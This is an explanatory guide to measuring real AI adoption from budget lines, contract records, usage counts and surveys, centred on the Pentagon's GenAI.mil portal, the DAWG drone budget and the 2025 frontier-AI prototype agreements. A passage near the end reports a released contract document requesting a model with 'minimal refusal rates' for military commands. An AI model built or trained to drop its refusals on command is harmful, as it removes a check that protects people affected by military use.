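# Inferring real AI adoption from budgets, contracts, hiring and field trials

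## What counts as adoption, and what records it leaves

AI adoption is the use of artificial intelligence in an organization's regular work. Legislators want to know how much of it there is before they fund more, investors before they price a company, and defense analysts so they can compare the American and Chinese militaries. Most of what they hear comes from the organizations themselves, in speeches, press releases and shareholder calls. But deployment also leaves records, because somebody has to pay for it, staff it or account for it. Analysts can often tell how far a project has progressed from its budget lines, contracts, invoices, job postings, delivery receipts, trial reports and login counts.

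An organization's stated priority is what it says it is doing or will do with AI, and its revealed priority is what its spending, hiring and operations show it is doing. People use "adoption" to mean buying a tool, using it at all, or using it heavily, and measures of the three can differ several-fold within one organization.

### Why official statements err both ways

Official figures for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, are hard to reconcile. The portal opened to service members, civilian staff and contractors in December 2025. Two months later, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) claimed more than one million "unique users", a count that includes anyone who tried it once, in a press release titled *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that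 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). That same month the department said that just over 1.6 million people "have used" the portal. If both figures were right, nearly everyone who had ever used the portal was using it daily.

In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million used it "pretty much every day" (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Michael's daily figure in June was three times as high, so they were probably not both right. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026) later reported a weekly count from another senior official that exceeds the total number of people Mazol said had ever used the portal. Perhaps one official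 was counting accounts and another was counting people.

Officials have reasons to round up usage figures. Michael gave the daily figure in a talk that also argued for more computing capacity, for which the Pentagon was then requesting close to $30 billion. Vendors often count access. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) states that more than one million government employees "already have access" to ChatGPT. When the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its portal, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported an even larger number in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. The number of people with access to a tool is an upper limit on how many use it, not an estimate.

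Company executives can benefit immediately from announcing AI work. Shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600 percent on a vague AI announcement. *Allbirds' 600% stock surge says a lot* (Dhanorkar, 2026) treats the case as typical of "AI washing", the overstating of a firm's AI work. The best systematic evidence is in *AI Washing* (Li, 2025), which compares talk with staffing at 721 US public companies outside the technology sector between 2016 and mid-2024. Li measured talk by how much of management's prepared remarks on earnings calls dealt with the firm's own AI work, and staffing by the share of the firm's jobs whose descriptions contained AI terms. Companies that talked more did employ more AI staff, but mainly because big, well-funded companies do more of both. When a company increased its talk, its AI staffing did not rise over the next two years. Before 2019 it did, so talking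 without hiring seems to be fairly new. After ChatGPT came out, companies whose chief executives stood to gain or lose the most from the share price increased their talk sharply compared with those whose chief executives had the least at stake, and barely changed their staffing.

On a later conference poster, Li estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in AI talk lifted a firm's share price by about 0.2 percent over three days, a gain that reversed within a year. Li also counted 246 cases in which such talk was followed by two years without an AI hire. Li looked only at AI that firms build in-house, so the method could miss a heavy user that buys all its tools and has no AI staff. Much of what executives say is also a forecast. In the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity*, about 95 percent of the earnings-call sentences that link AI to productivity refer to future gains.

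Undercounting gets less attention, and some of it is due to secrecy. Civilian agencies in the US must publish an inventory of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt, as GAO (the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress) notes. The 2025 inventory lists about 3,600 uses, and FedScoop points out that it also leaves out the intelligence agencies. The inventory overcounts too, because it includes pilots, projects not yet running, and retired systems, which make up roughly 9 percent of the entries. Nobody can calculate how far these errors offset each other.

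The rest of the undercount comes from staff who use AI without telling anyone. An MIT study covered by Fortune (2025) found that 40 percent of companies had bought official chatbot subscriptions, while employees at more than 90 percent regularly used personal ones. The sample was small, with interviews at 52 organizations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. The computer maker Lenovo, which is not a neutral party, surveyed 6,000 employees at large organizations and found a similar pattern. Over 70 percent used AI weekly, and up to a third did so without oversight from the IT department, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*.

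Asking people whether they use AI doesn't reliably measure adoption. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) note in *Underreporting of AI use* that survey estimates can differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. They asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use, and the reported rate was some 30 points higher for peers. Shame would explain that gap, though KQED adds that students may overestimate how much their peers use AI. At work, the bias may well run in the opposite direction. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggests that employees may overreport their use where the employer wants AI used, and Imas agrees that context matters. Surveys of firms and surveys of workers also disagree, for partly different reasons.

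### From announcement to regular use

Between the first speech and the daily habit a project passes through several stages, and most of them leave a record somewhere.

| Stage | Government record | Company equivalent | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Speech, strategy, press release | Press release | Somebody wants the project associated with them |
| Budget request | Budget documents sent to the legislature | Internal bid for funds, rarely public | Leaders ranked it high enough to ask |
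| Appropriation | Act of the legislature | Approved budget | Money is available |
| Obligation | Signed contract or order | Signed contract | The buyer has a supplier and a legal commitment |
| Outlay | Payment record | Payment | Money reached the supplier |
| Delivery | Acceptance record, licenses assigned | Licenses assigned | Staff could use the tool |
| Regular use | Usage logs, reports from the field | Active users | Staff do use it |

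A budget request is the sum an executive asks the legislature for, and it provides no money itself. An appropriation is the sum the legislature then grants by law, which can be smaller or larger than the request, or nothing. The US Congress also passes authorization acts, which often say that a sum is "authorized to be appropriated". The Congressional Budget Office's guide to budget terms explains that this wording means the money must still come from a later act. Reconciliation funding is one-time money that Congress provides through a special budget procedure outside the yearly appropriations. A program that depends on it can have a large budget one year and none the next.

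An obligation is money the government has legally committed, usually by signing a contract or an order. An outlay is money it has paid out. The two amounts often differ only because of timing, since a supplier with six months of work still to do will not yet have invoiced for it. Congress can also cancel money that an agency has not yet obligated, which CBO's guide lists under rescissions. GAO's *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005) is the usual reference for terms missing from that guide.

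A request for proposal (RFP) is a buyer's published call for bids. It shows what the buyer wants, but the buyer may never get it. An award notice is the published record that a supplier won. It usually leads with the contract ceiling, or potential value, which is the most the buyer could spend if it used every option and placed every order. In the US, many AI deals are other transaction agreements (OTAs), flexible arrangements outside standard procurement rules that agencies use largely for prototypes.

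Transition is a prototype's move into production or regular use. Sources differ on what counts as transition, which makes their success rates hard to compare. A military project that transitions may become a program of record, with its own budget line and a multiyear funding plan. Many projects never transition, and people in defense call the stretch between a working prototype and funded production the valley of death. The share of earlier projects that transitioned is an example of a base rate, which is the share of similar past cases that had a given outcome.

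The stages do not always run in this order. A software vendor may bill for a year's subscription before anyone logs in, and a free trial can produce regular users before there is any contract. Funding at one stage also does not guarantee that the next will follow. A Pentagon drone program had funding and high-level backing but still missed its delivery target.

### Revealed preference and its limits

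The case for trusting payments over speeches comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed working out what consumers prefer from what they buy, since nobody can observe their satisfaction directly. Someone who buys apples when pears are just as affordable reveals a preference for apples, whatever they say about pears. By the same reasoning, a ministry that calls AI its first priority but spends its spare money on vehicles reveals a preference for vehicles.

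Inferring adoption from a purchase works best when the same person chooses, pays for and uses the product. In a large organization, a procurement office buys the tool, a finance office pays for it, and the staff who are supposed to use it may never have asked for it. A signed contract therefore shows the priorities of whoever signed it, and an organization can spend money on tools that nobody opens. CBO notes that federal funds often expire if an agency doesn't obligate them within a set period, so a contract signed in the last weeks of the fiscal year, which ends on September 30, may show mainly that an office had money left.

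Free and bundled tools cause the opposite problem, because agencies can use them without leaving a purchase record. From October 2026, OpenAI charges US governments at every level, including tribal governments, no license fee for ChatGPT, instead of the standard $15 per user per month. A million users would generate $180 million a year in license fees at the standard price and none under this agreement. To an analyst tracking license purchases, adoption would appear to collapse in the month it became cheaper. Usage is still billed, at half price, and those charges are arguably a better record because, unlike license fees, they grow with use. An AI feature added to an office suite the agency already pays for may leave no separate record.

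### Fixing the question first

The question "Has the Pentagon adopted AI?" is too vague for people to agree on an answer. To be answerable from records, a question needs to specify the organization, the kind of AI, the level of use and the date. Researchers who don't write these down before opening a database may be tempted to find a number and then decide that it measures adoption.

Naming the organization includes stating its size, because the adoption rate depends on it. The same number of near-daily users is 14 percent of the 3.5 million people Michael cited, but 17 percent of the 3 million Mazol cited. The kind of AI also matters, because an organization can use one kind widely and another not at all. GenAI.mil is for job descriptions and reports to Congress, and Michael said at the June event that the discussion was about "the average employee", not warfighters. Its user count can't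 be used to judge whether AI helps plan strikes, because that work happens in other systems under other budgets.

An adoption question is usually most misleading when it leaves the level of use vague. A workable version of the Pentagon question could ask what share of the department's personnel used GenAI.mil almost every working day in September 2026. Mazol's answer comes to 17 percent, while the same official's figure for personnel who had ever used it is 57 percent. Neither figure can be found in a contract database or a count of projects. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) says federal agencies "reportedly" more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, but a reader still needs to know whether that means the number of listed projects or the number of people working with them.

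### One contract, five headlines

Take an invented example. An agency signs a contract for an AI writing assistant. The contract has a ceiling of $200 million. So far the agency has obligated $10 million and paid $4 million. It has assigned 5,000 licenses, and 900 people use the assistant in a typical week. A reporter could truthfully write any of these:

- Agency signs $200 million AI deal
- Agency commits $10 million to AI
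- Agency has spent $4 million on AI
- 5,000 staff get AI assistant
- 900 staff use AI assistant every week

The sum in the top headline is fifty times the $4 million the agency has paid. Only 18 percent of license holders use the tool weekly, so the cost to date is $800 per license but more than $4,400 per weekly user. Only the last headline measures regular use, and it omits the size of the agency's workforce, so its 900 users could be most of a small agency or a tiny share of a large one. The low figures can also understate adoption. Spending $4 million may be a fast start if the contract is three months old, and the count of 900 excludes anyone who prefers a personal account on their own phone.

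In real award notices, the sum obligated at award can be an even smaller share of the contract's value. In June 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a prototype other transaction agreement (OTA) with OpenAI. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists its value as $200,000,000 and the sum obligated at award as $1,999,998, or 1 percent. The same day's notices show that the Air Force obligated $8.8 million at award on a $2.18 billion contract for cockpit electronics, and that the Navy obligated nothing on a $467 million contract because it commits money only as it places each order.

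The later record of the OpenAI agreement is HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of federal award data last modified in March 2026. In it, the end date is a year later, in June 2027, and the potential value is one dollar higher, at $1,999,999. Either the $200 million was never entered in that field or it no longer applies. Five months later the Pentagon put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, so the low figure isn't good evidence that it had lost interest in OpenAI.

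## Finding AI in a government budget

Government AI projects usually appear in a budget before they appear in a contract, so budgets are a sensible place to start. They show purchases or planned purchases, but not use. The procedure is to choose a definition of AI, find the budget lines that fit it, separate research money from procurement money, and then follow each line from request to appropriation to obligation. These steps are simple in principle but take time because agencies scatter AI spending across lines with other names.

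### The definition decides the total

For fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024, the Pentagon said it was requesting $1.8 billion for AI, but it could not immediately list what that sum covered. Analysts at Deltek, a market-research firm, search the Pentagon's budget documents for keywords every year. In *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024), they found $20.9 billion in programs related to AI and machine learning, roughly twelve times the official figure.

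Deltek's total is so high partly because it counts all of a program's money if any part of the program uses AI, since the published figures don't allow a finer split. If a $600 million missile-defense program spent $15 million on AI software that sorts radar signals, Deltek would count the full $600 million. Its analysts disclose this and warn that the sums are not the AI budget of any part of the department.

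The official figure of $1.8 billion, by contrast, is probably too low. If officials counted only the projects they think of as AI, they would miss the $15 million of radar software, and a large military has many programs like that. Without a list of what was counted, nobody outside the department can check. Deltek's higher count of $20.9 billion has gaps too, so it isn't a ceiling. Deltek searched mainly the research and procurement budgets, so it would miss AI that the Pentagon rents or subscribes to out of its operating budget, along with anything in classified documents.

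The keyword count is probably a better guide to the mix of spending than to the total. About 95 percent of the $20.9 billion was for research, and only about $1.1 billion was for procurement. Excluding operating costs, the Pentagon planned to spend far more on developing AI than on buying it, even by this generous definition.

GAO found that the Pentagon's AI strategies lacked full information on the resources needed to carry them out, so they are little help in choosing between the two counts.

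The 2027 request has the same problem within a single document. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) covers the $350 billion that the department hoped to get through reconciliation. Budget officials call this money "mandatory", and they call the money in the yearly appropriations acts "discretionary". One chapter, on new technology and autonomy, adds up to $102.5 billion. Slightly more than half of that is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office that tests drones and the software that lets them work together, and which replaced an earlier drone program called Replicator. How much of the chapter is AI depends on the rule an analyst picks:

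| What counts as AI | What that includes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Budget lines with "AI" in the line's own title | One line for AI computing infrastructure | $4.2 billion |
| Programs with "AI" in the program title | All AI computing infrastructure, a classified deterrence program, and a set of showcase AI projects | $48.9 billion |
| The same, plus software for autonomous systems | Adds DAWG's "collaborative autonomy" work | $53.4 billion |
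| The whole chapter | Adds the rest of DAWG, including drones, drone defenses and leased logistics sites | $102.5 billion |

The $4.2 billion count is too narrow for almost any purpose. The department put most of its AI infrastructure money, $29.5 billion, in a line called "Major Equipment, OSD" (the Office of the Secretary of Defense), and the $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" in one called "Multi-Domain Joint Operations". The $102.5 billion count is too broad for anyone asking about software. An analyst could defend either of the middle rules if they used the same one for every year compared. Comparing the $102.5 billion with the $1.8 billion of two years earlier would give 57-fold growth, with no way to tell how much of it came from the change of definition.

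### Reading the budget documents

The Pentagon sorts its budget by type of spending and publishes a summary table for each. The R-1 covers research and development, the P-1 procurement, the O-1 operation and maintenance (roughly, running costs), and the M-1 military personnel. The tables give each item's name and amount but almost no description.

Budget documents also vary in detail. In the O-1 and M-1, the House Appropriations Committee (2025) requires a breakdown to the level of the "sub-activity group", which can be as broad as an entire agency. For example, the 2027 reconciliation request puts $12.3 billion for AI infrastructure in the operating line of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's IT. The same line includes $85 million for repairing buildings. Anyone reading only the line's title would see only an increase in the agency's running costs.

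Research lines are narrower. Each is a program element with a code that stays the same from year to year. DAWG's code is 0604539D8Z, where 06 marks research and development and D8Z marks the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

Every research line also belongs to a budget activity, which indicates how mature the work is. Activities 01 to 03 run from basic research to advanced technology development. Activity 04 is for prototypes, 05 for developing and demonstrating a complete system, and 07 for improving systems already in service or approved for production. Activity 06 covers management and test facilities, and 08 is a newer category for software. If a project moves from 03 to 04 to 05 over several years, and then a matching line appears in the P-1, the project is probably on its way to regular use. The third and fourth digits of the code often match the budget activity, but not always.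 For example, the F-35 fighter's upgrade line has 04 in its code but belongs to activity 07.

The detail is in the justification books, which the military services and defense agencies send to Congress along with the tables. For each research line, the books describe the program's purpose, what it did with last year's money and what it would do with next year's. They usually give figures for at least three years and often name the contractors for larger development projects. An AI project inside a bigger program may appear only in these books, so a keyword search needs to cover them as well as the tables.

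Each result then has to be read individually. In the 2027 request, a search for "AI" also finds AI2, a $576 million line whose full name is Acquisition Integration and Interoperability. Searching for the code is more reliable than searching for a program's name, which can vary between documents. The department's table lists DAWG's reconciliation money under the program title "Drone Dominance", and Senate appropriators call DAWG the "Defense Autonomous Working Group".

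The largest AI requests for 2027 have some of the thinnest documentation. *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that about 70 percent of the reconciliation request is in department-wide accounts, with limited information in the public justification material. CSIS notes that this gives the Secretary's office a lot of flexibility and makes it harder for Congress to oversee the spending. The mandatory budget overview covers DAWG's $53.6 billion in one paragraph, a small table and five bullet points. For the $2.4 billion deterrence program, it offers one sentence about "disruptive capabilities" and a note that the details are classified.

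### Research money and procurement money

Separating research from procurement is meant to show whether the military is still experimenting with a technology or has started buying it in quantity. With DAWG the accounts give a misleading answer. The whole $53.6 billion is in a research line, under the budget activity for prototypes, yet the department splits it like this:

- $16.9 billion to buy drones and other uncrewed systems for use in the air, on land and at sea
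- $14.4 billion for defenses against other people's drones, including protection for more than 250 sites
- $13.5 billion for logistics, such as leased sites and thousands of container platforms
- $4.5 billion for the software and controls that let autonomous systems work together
- $4.3 billion for training, exercises and personnel

By that account, buying drones is the largest item in what is officially a prototype program. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* quotes Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who oversees force structure and resources for the Joint Staff, on why the money is in the research budget. He said research funds can pay for equipment, but the military typically doesn't use them to buy "a large lot" of any one thing, and DAWG would keep changing what it buys. That seems a fair reason, since drone designs become outdated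 quickly. But an analyst who counts only P-1 lines as purchases would miss nearly $17 billion of them.

The AI infrastructure request, by contrast, includes no research money. Of its $46 billion, $33.7 billion is for equipment and $12.3 billion is for running costs, so on paper the department is buying existing technology. But data centers and chips only provide capacity, and the request doesn't establish what the military would run on them.

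DAWG's breakdown also illustrates why counting whole programs tends to overstate AI spending. The software that makes the systems autonomous is about 8 percent of the total. Some of the other 92 percent would buy equipment with AI on board, but a leased warehouse would not include AI, and a net or gun that stops drones might not either.

### The DAWG request in Congress

DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, an increase of 24,070 percent by Breaking Defense's calculation. About $1 billion of that was in the base budget, the ordinary discretionary request. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation act that Congress had not yet passed.

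Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that the department made this choice because it would have more freedom over when to obligate the money, many of the items were one-time increases, and the technology was changing fast. Breaking Defense called the choice a gamble because Congress was already unlikely to pass another reconciliation act.

How much an analyst can infer from the request also depends on where the department put it. In the base budget, money for drones comes out of the same total as money for ships, aircraft and pay. A reconciliation request adds to that total, so the department can ask for DAWG money without giving up anything else. The $1 billion in the base budget is therefore better evidence of where DAWG ranks among the Pentagon's priorities. It was about a tenth of one percent of the $1.1 trillion base request. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House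 subcommittee on defense spending, made a related complaint in April, when he told Air Force officials to put priority needs in the base budget or in a supplemental request, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The House Appropriations Committee kept DAWG's $1 billion base portion in its 2027 defense bill, which it approved by 34 votes to 27 on June 24, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). It did not address the reconciliation part, and neither did the two committees that write the authorization acts, according to *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) by Forecast International, a defense-market research firm. The firm lists all of DAWG's $54.6 billion among the biggest losses if reconciliation fails. That slightly overstates the loss, since the House committee kept the base portion.

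The reconciliation money was already in doubt in June, when two senior Republican appropriators, Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, doubted that another reconciliation bill with defense funding would pass, Insinna (2026) reported in *'Not an option'*. In July the House passed a budget resolution, which must precede a reconciliation bill, with $60 billion for defense instead of the $350 billion requested. DAWG's share of the request would have used almost 90 percent of the $60 billion. According to Forecast International, the smaller package was mainly for costs connected with the war in Iran, particularly replacing munitions. The Senate put off voting on its own version, which also had $60 billion, according to CSIS.

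In November, Senate appropriators published a draft that moved nearly $69 billion of the requested reconciliation money into the ordinary budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the draft, *Defense, 2027*, lists "additional discretionary funding of $3 billion" for DAWG, "to build more of these necessary drone efforts into the base budget". The words "additional" and "more" suggest that the $3 billion adds to the $1 billion base request, which would bring the total to about $4 billion.

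That reading is likely but not certain. The summary adds that the committee has spread its drone and counter-drone funds across the military services, so some of the $3 billion may not be in DAWG's own line. Additions in a summary can also hide cuts elsewhere. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends almost $92 billion above the request for the senators' priorities, but its total is $25 million below the request, so the senators must have cut about as much from other items. An analyst who needs DAWG's exact sum can look for its code in the line-by-line tables that accompany the bill.

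If the total is $4 billion, the Senate draft would cut DAWG's request by 93 percent but still give it nearly 18 times as much as it had the year before. The comparison with the previous year is the better measure of whether the Pentagon is adopting autonomous weapons, because DAWG never had the money it requested. Some of the work may also continue under another name, which tracking only DAWG's budget line would miss. The same draft adds $2 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which works on defending against drones, and DAWG had asked for $14.4 billion for that purpose.

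The rest of the reconciliation request now has very little chance of passing. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026). He thought a smaller bill might still be possible, but its purpose would be to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget. Forecast International reported that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Reconciliation lets a Senate majority pass a bill without votes from the minority, and Republicans will lose that majority in January.

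As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a full-year defense appropriation for fiscal 2027. The government is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends the previous year's funding. The House gave it final approval on September 1, and it lasts until December 11 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Congress will most likely pass another stopgap next. Senator Mike Rounds, an appropriator, expects one lasting until "sometime in February or March" (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). That would leave the decision on DAWG to the new Congress.

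According to CSIS, the Pentagon can't start new programs or raise production rates under a stopgap unless Congress writes in an exception. A stopgap also covers only programs that had discretionary money the year before. If all of DAWG's $225.9 million was discretionary and the stopgap pays it out evenly, DAWG will have received about $45 million for the ten weeks to December 11. This estimate is rough, but it is closer to what DAWG can spend this autumn than any figure in the request. By CSIS's count, the Pentagon has begun 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 under a stopgap or a shutdown, so a new AI program is likely to start months later than its budget documents imply.

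### From appropriation to obligation

Even after Congress grants money, the Pentagon may take years to commit it. In July 2025 Congress passed a reconciliation act that included about $157 billion for defense, by CSIS's figure. Almost a year later the Pentagon had obligated only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which would leave nearly $80 billion of CSIS's total uncommitted. The committee considers this pace much slower than that of ordinary appropriations.

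The committee has a stake in this argument, because it writes the yearly appropriations bills and cites the figure to argue for putting more defense money into them. The pace also looks less slow given the legal deadline. The Pentagon has until the end of fiscal 2029, a little over four years from passage, to obligate these funds. At an even pace, it would have committed about a quarter in the first year, but it committed about half. Ordinary appropriations probably move faster because they expire sooner, usually after two years for research money and one for operating money.

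Slow obligation is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon has lost interest in a program. Hurst listed the freedom to wait as a reason for using reconciliation, and said that the Pentagon's loan office might hold money back for a later year if it didn't see enough good opportunities. But the 50 percent figure does mean that a reconciliation appropriation can't be treated as one year's spending. An analyst who added the whole $157 billion to the Pentagon's activity for the year would have overstated the commitments by about $80 billion. The backlog can also affect later requests. According to CSIS, Democratic senators questioned why the Pentagon needed a supplemental appropriation while money from the 2025 act was still unobligated.

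The amount in a budget line can also change after Congress appropriates it. The Pentagon can move money between lines, which is called reprogramming, under rules that Congress sets, and larger transfers need congressional approval. The simplest way to check for changes is to compare the original appropriation with the figure for the completed year in a later justification book. An analyst needs the contract records to find out who received the money.

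### Old programs with new names

Relabeling an existing program as AI takes little effort, and it may help a program office win money when its superiors or Congress favor AI. For example, suppose a hypothetical program called Automated Image Processing has a budget of $40 million. Its managers rename it AI-Enabled Image Exploitation and get $42 million the next year. A keyword count of AI spending rises by $42 million, although the military is spending only $2 million more on the same work.

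Good measurements of how common this is are hard to find, but Deltek's counts offer a hint. Its total for AI-related programs fell by $2.4 billion between fiscal 2023 and the 2025 request, even though it counted more programs. More programs may have begun using AI, or more may have begun mentioning it. Most of the fall in dollars came from one or two big programs in each part of the department, such as an Army missile-defense program, and many of those seemed to consist largely of other technology. Deltek concludes that the falling total may not mean the Pentagon was spending less on AI.

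Tracing a single budget line over time is more reliable than comparing totals. The analyst looks up the line's code in the justification books for the past five years or so. If the title gained the words "artificial intelligence" in one of those years, the analyst checks whether anything else changed at the same time. New contractors, new kinds of work or a jump in funding suggest a real change. If the same contractors are delivering the same things for about the same money, probably only the name has changed.

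Some budget lines have no history under their current code because a reorganization changed the code. The analyst can look for lines in the same account that dropped to zero in the year the new code appeared, and for the notes about transfers that budget books often include. DAWG needs this check because it absorbed Replicator, so part of its early budget continues older work. A rename can't explain all of a request 240 times the previous year's budget, but it might explain parts of it. For the $14.4 billion of drone defenses, for example, an analyst could check which offices were paying for similar equipment in 2026 and whether their lines shrank.

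New AI work can also be funded under an old program name. The title "Multi-Domain Joint Operations" doesn't mention AI, and the program has a request for an extra $2.4 billion in 2027. Only the program title in the reconciliation table connects that money to AI. A trace through earlier budgets should therefore cover any line whose budget jumps without an obvious reason, even if no keyword search would find it.

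The people asking for the money write the descriptions in the justification books, so these descriptions are the part most likely to change with fashion. Contractor names, quantities and delivery dates are harder to rewrite, and an analyst can check them against other records.

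## Reading government contract records

A contract record shows which company won the work, how much the government has committed so far and how much more it could commit. It does not show whether anyone uses the product. An ordinary search of these records can also miss some of the most advanced AI systems, because US agencies get them through flexible agreements, resellers and near-free offers.

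### How to search

Most searches start at USAspending, the US government's free site for federal spending data, where an analyst can filter awards by keyword, agency, recipient, industry code and award type. The site has a serious gap for military AI because it omits other transaction agreements (OTAs), which the Pentagon favors for AI work, according to the researcher Jack Poulson in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Those agreements appear in a separate contract database, whose website began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov, a federal procurement site, in late February 2026. Poulson reports that viewing them there requires an account. Commercial sites such as HigherGov republish the federal data without that requirement, but their copy of a record may be months old.

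A keyword search covers the contract's description, which is often a single line. In January 2026 the Air Force placed an order for Google's classified and unclassified cloud services. The description on G2Xchange, another commercial site, does not mention AI. Google sells AI models through its cloud, so the order might pay for a lot of AI or none. Searching for vendors, product names and terms such as "machine learning" or "computer vision" finds more contracts than searching for "AI" alone, but also more false matches.

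Industry codes are less helpful. Federal agencies classify contracts with the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which has no code for AI. Most contracts that mention AI are in code 54, for professional, scientific and technical services, which also includes a lot of ordinary engineering and consulting. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no industry code at all, so filtering by code would remove them.

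The award type determines where to look for the money. In a Pentagon award number, the character after the two-digit year usually marks the type: C for an ordinary contract, D for an indefinite-delivery contract, F for an order and 9 for an OTA. An indefinite-delivery contract sets terms and a ceiling, and the government commits most of the money later, order by order. In July 2025, for example, the Air Force signed a $464 million contract of this type for maintaining a base in Oklahoma and obligated $15,000. An analyst has to find the orders to learn what the Air Force is buying. Adding the orders' potential value to the parent contract's ceiling would count the same money twice.

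Most large contracts also change after signing. Each change is a numbered modification, which can add money, take it back, extend the end date or widen the work. Analysts should sum obligations across all the modifications but take the potential value only from the latest one. Summing the potential value too can make a $10 million contract with four modifications look like $50 million.

HigherGov's record of the Air Force cloud order has the fields that matter most:

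| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total obligated | $1.0 million | What the Air Force has committed |
| Potential award | $7.6 million | What it could commit if it used every option |
| Current end date | December 2026 | When the period bought so far ends |
| Potential end date | December 2028 | When the order ends if the Air Force uses every option |
| Number of bidders | 1 | Nobody competed with the winner |
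| Subcontracts | 0 | Nobody has reported any, though some may exist |

If the Air Force extends the order in December 2026, the extension will be better evidence than the original award, because by then its staff will have had almost a year to try the service.

### The $200 million agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* treated the ceilings as the deals' value. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) gave a total of $800 million, but noted that the Pentagon would spend that much only if it exercised every option.

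The amount obligated was far smaller. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists $1,999,998 for each of the three new awards, the same amount OpenAI had received a month earlier. The total for the four companies was just under $8 million, or 1 percent of the headline sum.

A search for "xAI" in that notice finds nothing. The fourth award is listed under AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company whose entry has the same wording, value and obligation as those for Anthropic and Google. AIQ Phase is almost certainly the entity through which xAI signed, because the announcement by CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's AI office, came out the same day and names xAI, and the four award numbers are consecutive, ending in 0012 for OpenAI, 0013 for Google, 0014 for Anthropic and 0015 for AIQ Phase. Looking up neighboring award numbers is a quick way to find a known award that seems to be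 missing.

The database and the press release give different ceilings for the same four agreements. A month after the awards, HigherGov listed the potential value of Anthropic's agreement as $1,999,998 and called it 100 percent funded. The entries for Google and AIQ Phase were the same. OpenAI's record has the same discrepancy, and the other three had it within weeks of signing, so officials more likely entered only the part they had funded than dropped the $200 million ceiling. An analyst could find a combined ceiling of $800 million in the announcement and $8 million in the database.

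The three newer records date from August 2025, so they would not show any money added since. OpenAI's, from March 2026, still shows $2.0 million, although the work had grown by then. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes papers that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. On February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a document agreeing to an expanded version of the contract, as the Pentagon sought to put the companies' tools on its classified networks. The public record does not show how much the work had changed.

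Readers may also be unable to tell whether a released contract is the signed version. One of the released documents includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely declines a military command. OpenAI says that this document was a draft and that the company rejected the wording. Biddle reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed version, then told The Intercept within hours to disregard the confirmation.

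Obligations can be small even when the military uses these companies' models extensively. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the military and other national security agencies used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations until the end of February 2026. It seems unlikely that $2 million paid for all of that. Some of the use came through another company's system. Poulson reports that Claude supported Maven, the targeting system run by the data-analysis firm Palantir, during the war in Iran. The total of awards to Anthropic would leave out whatever the Pentagon paid Palantir for that.

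OpenAI also had a larger award that received little coverage. In October 2025 US Cyber Command signed a one-year agreement for "AI platform training" and obligated the full $3.5 million, according to HigherGov. That was 75 percent more than OpenAI had received under its $200 million agreement. Poulson calls it the company's largest public payout from the federal government and partly blames the disclosure rules for OTAs for the lack of coverage. The award's size may also have contributed, since the Pentagon's daily notices cover only larger awards.

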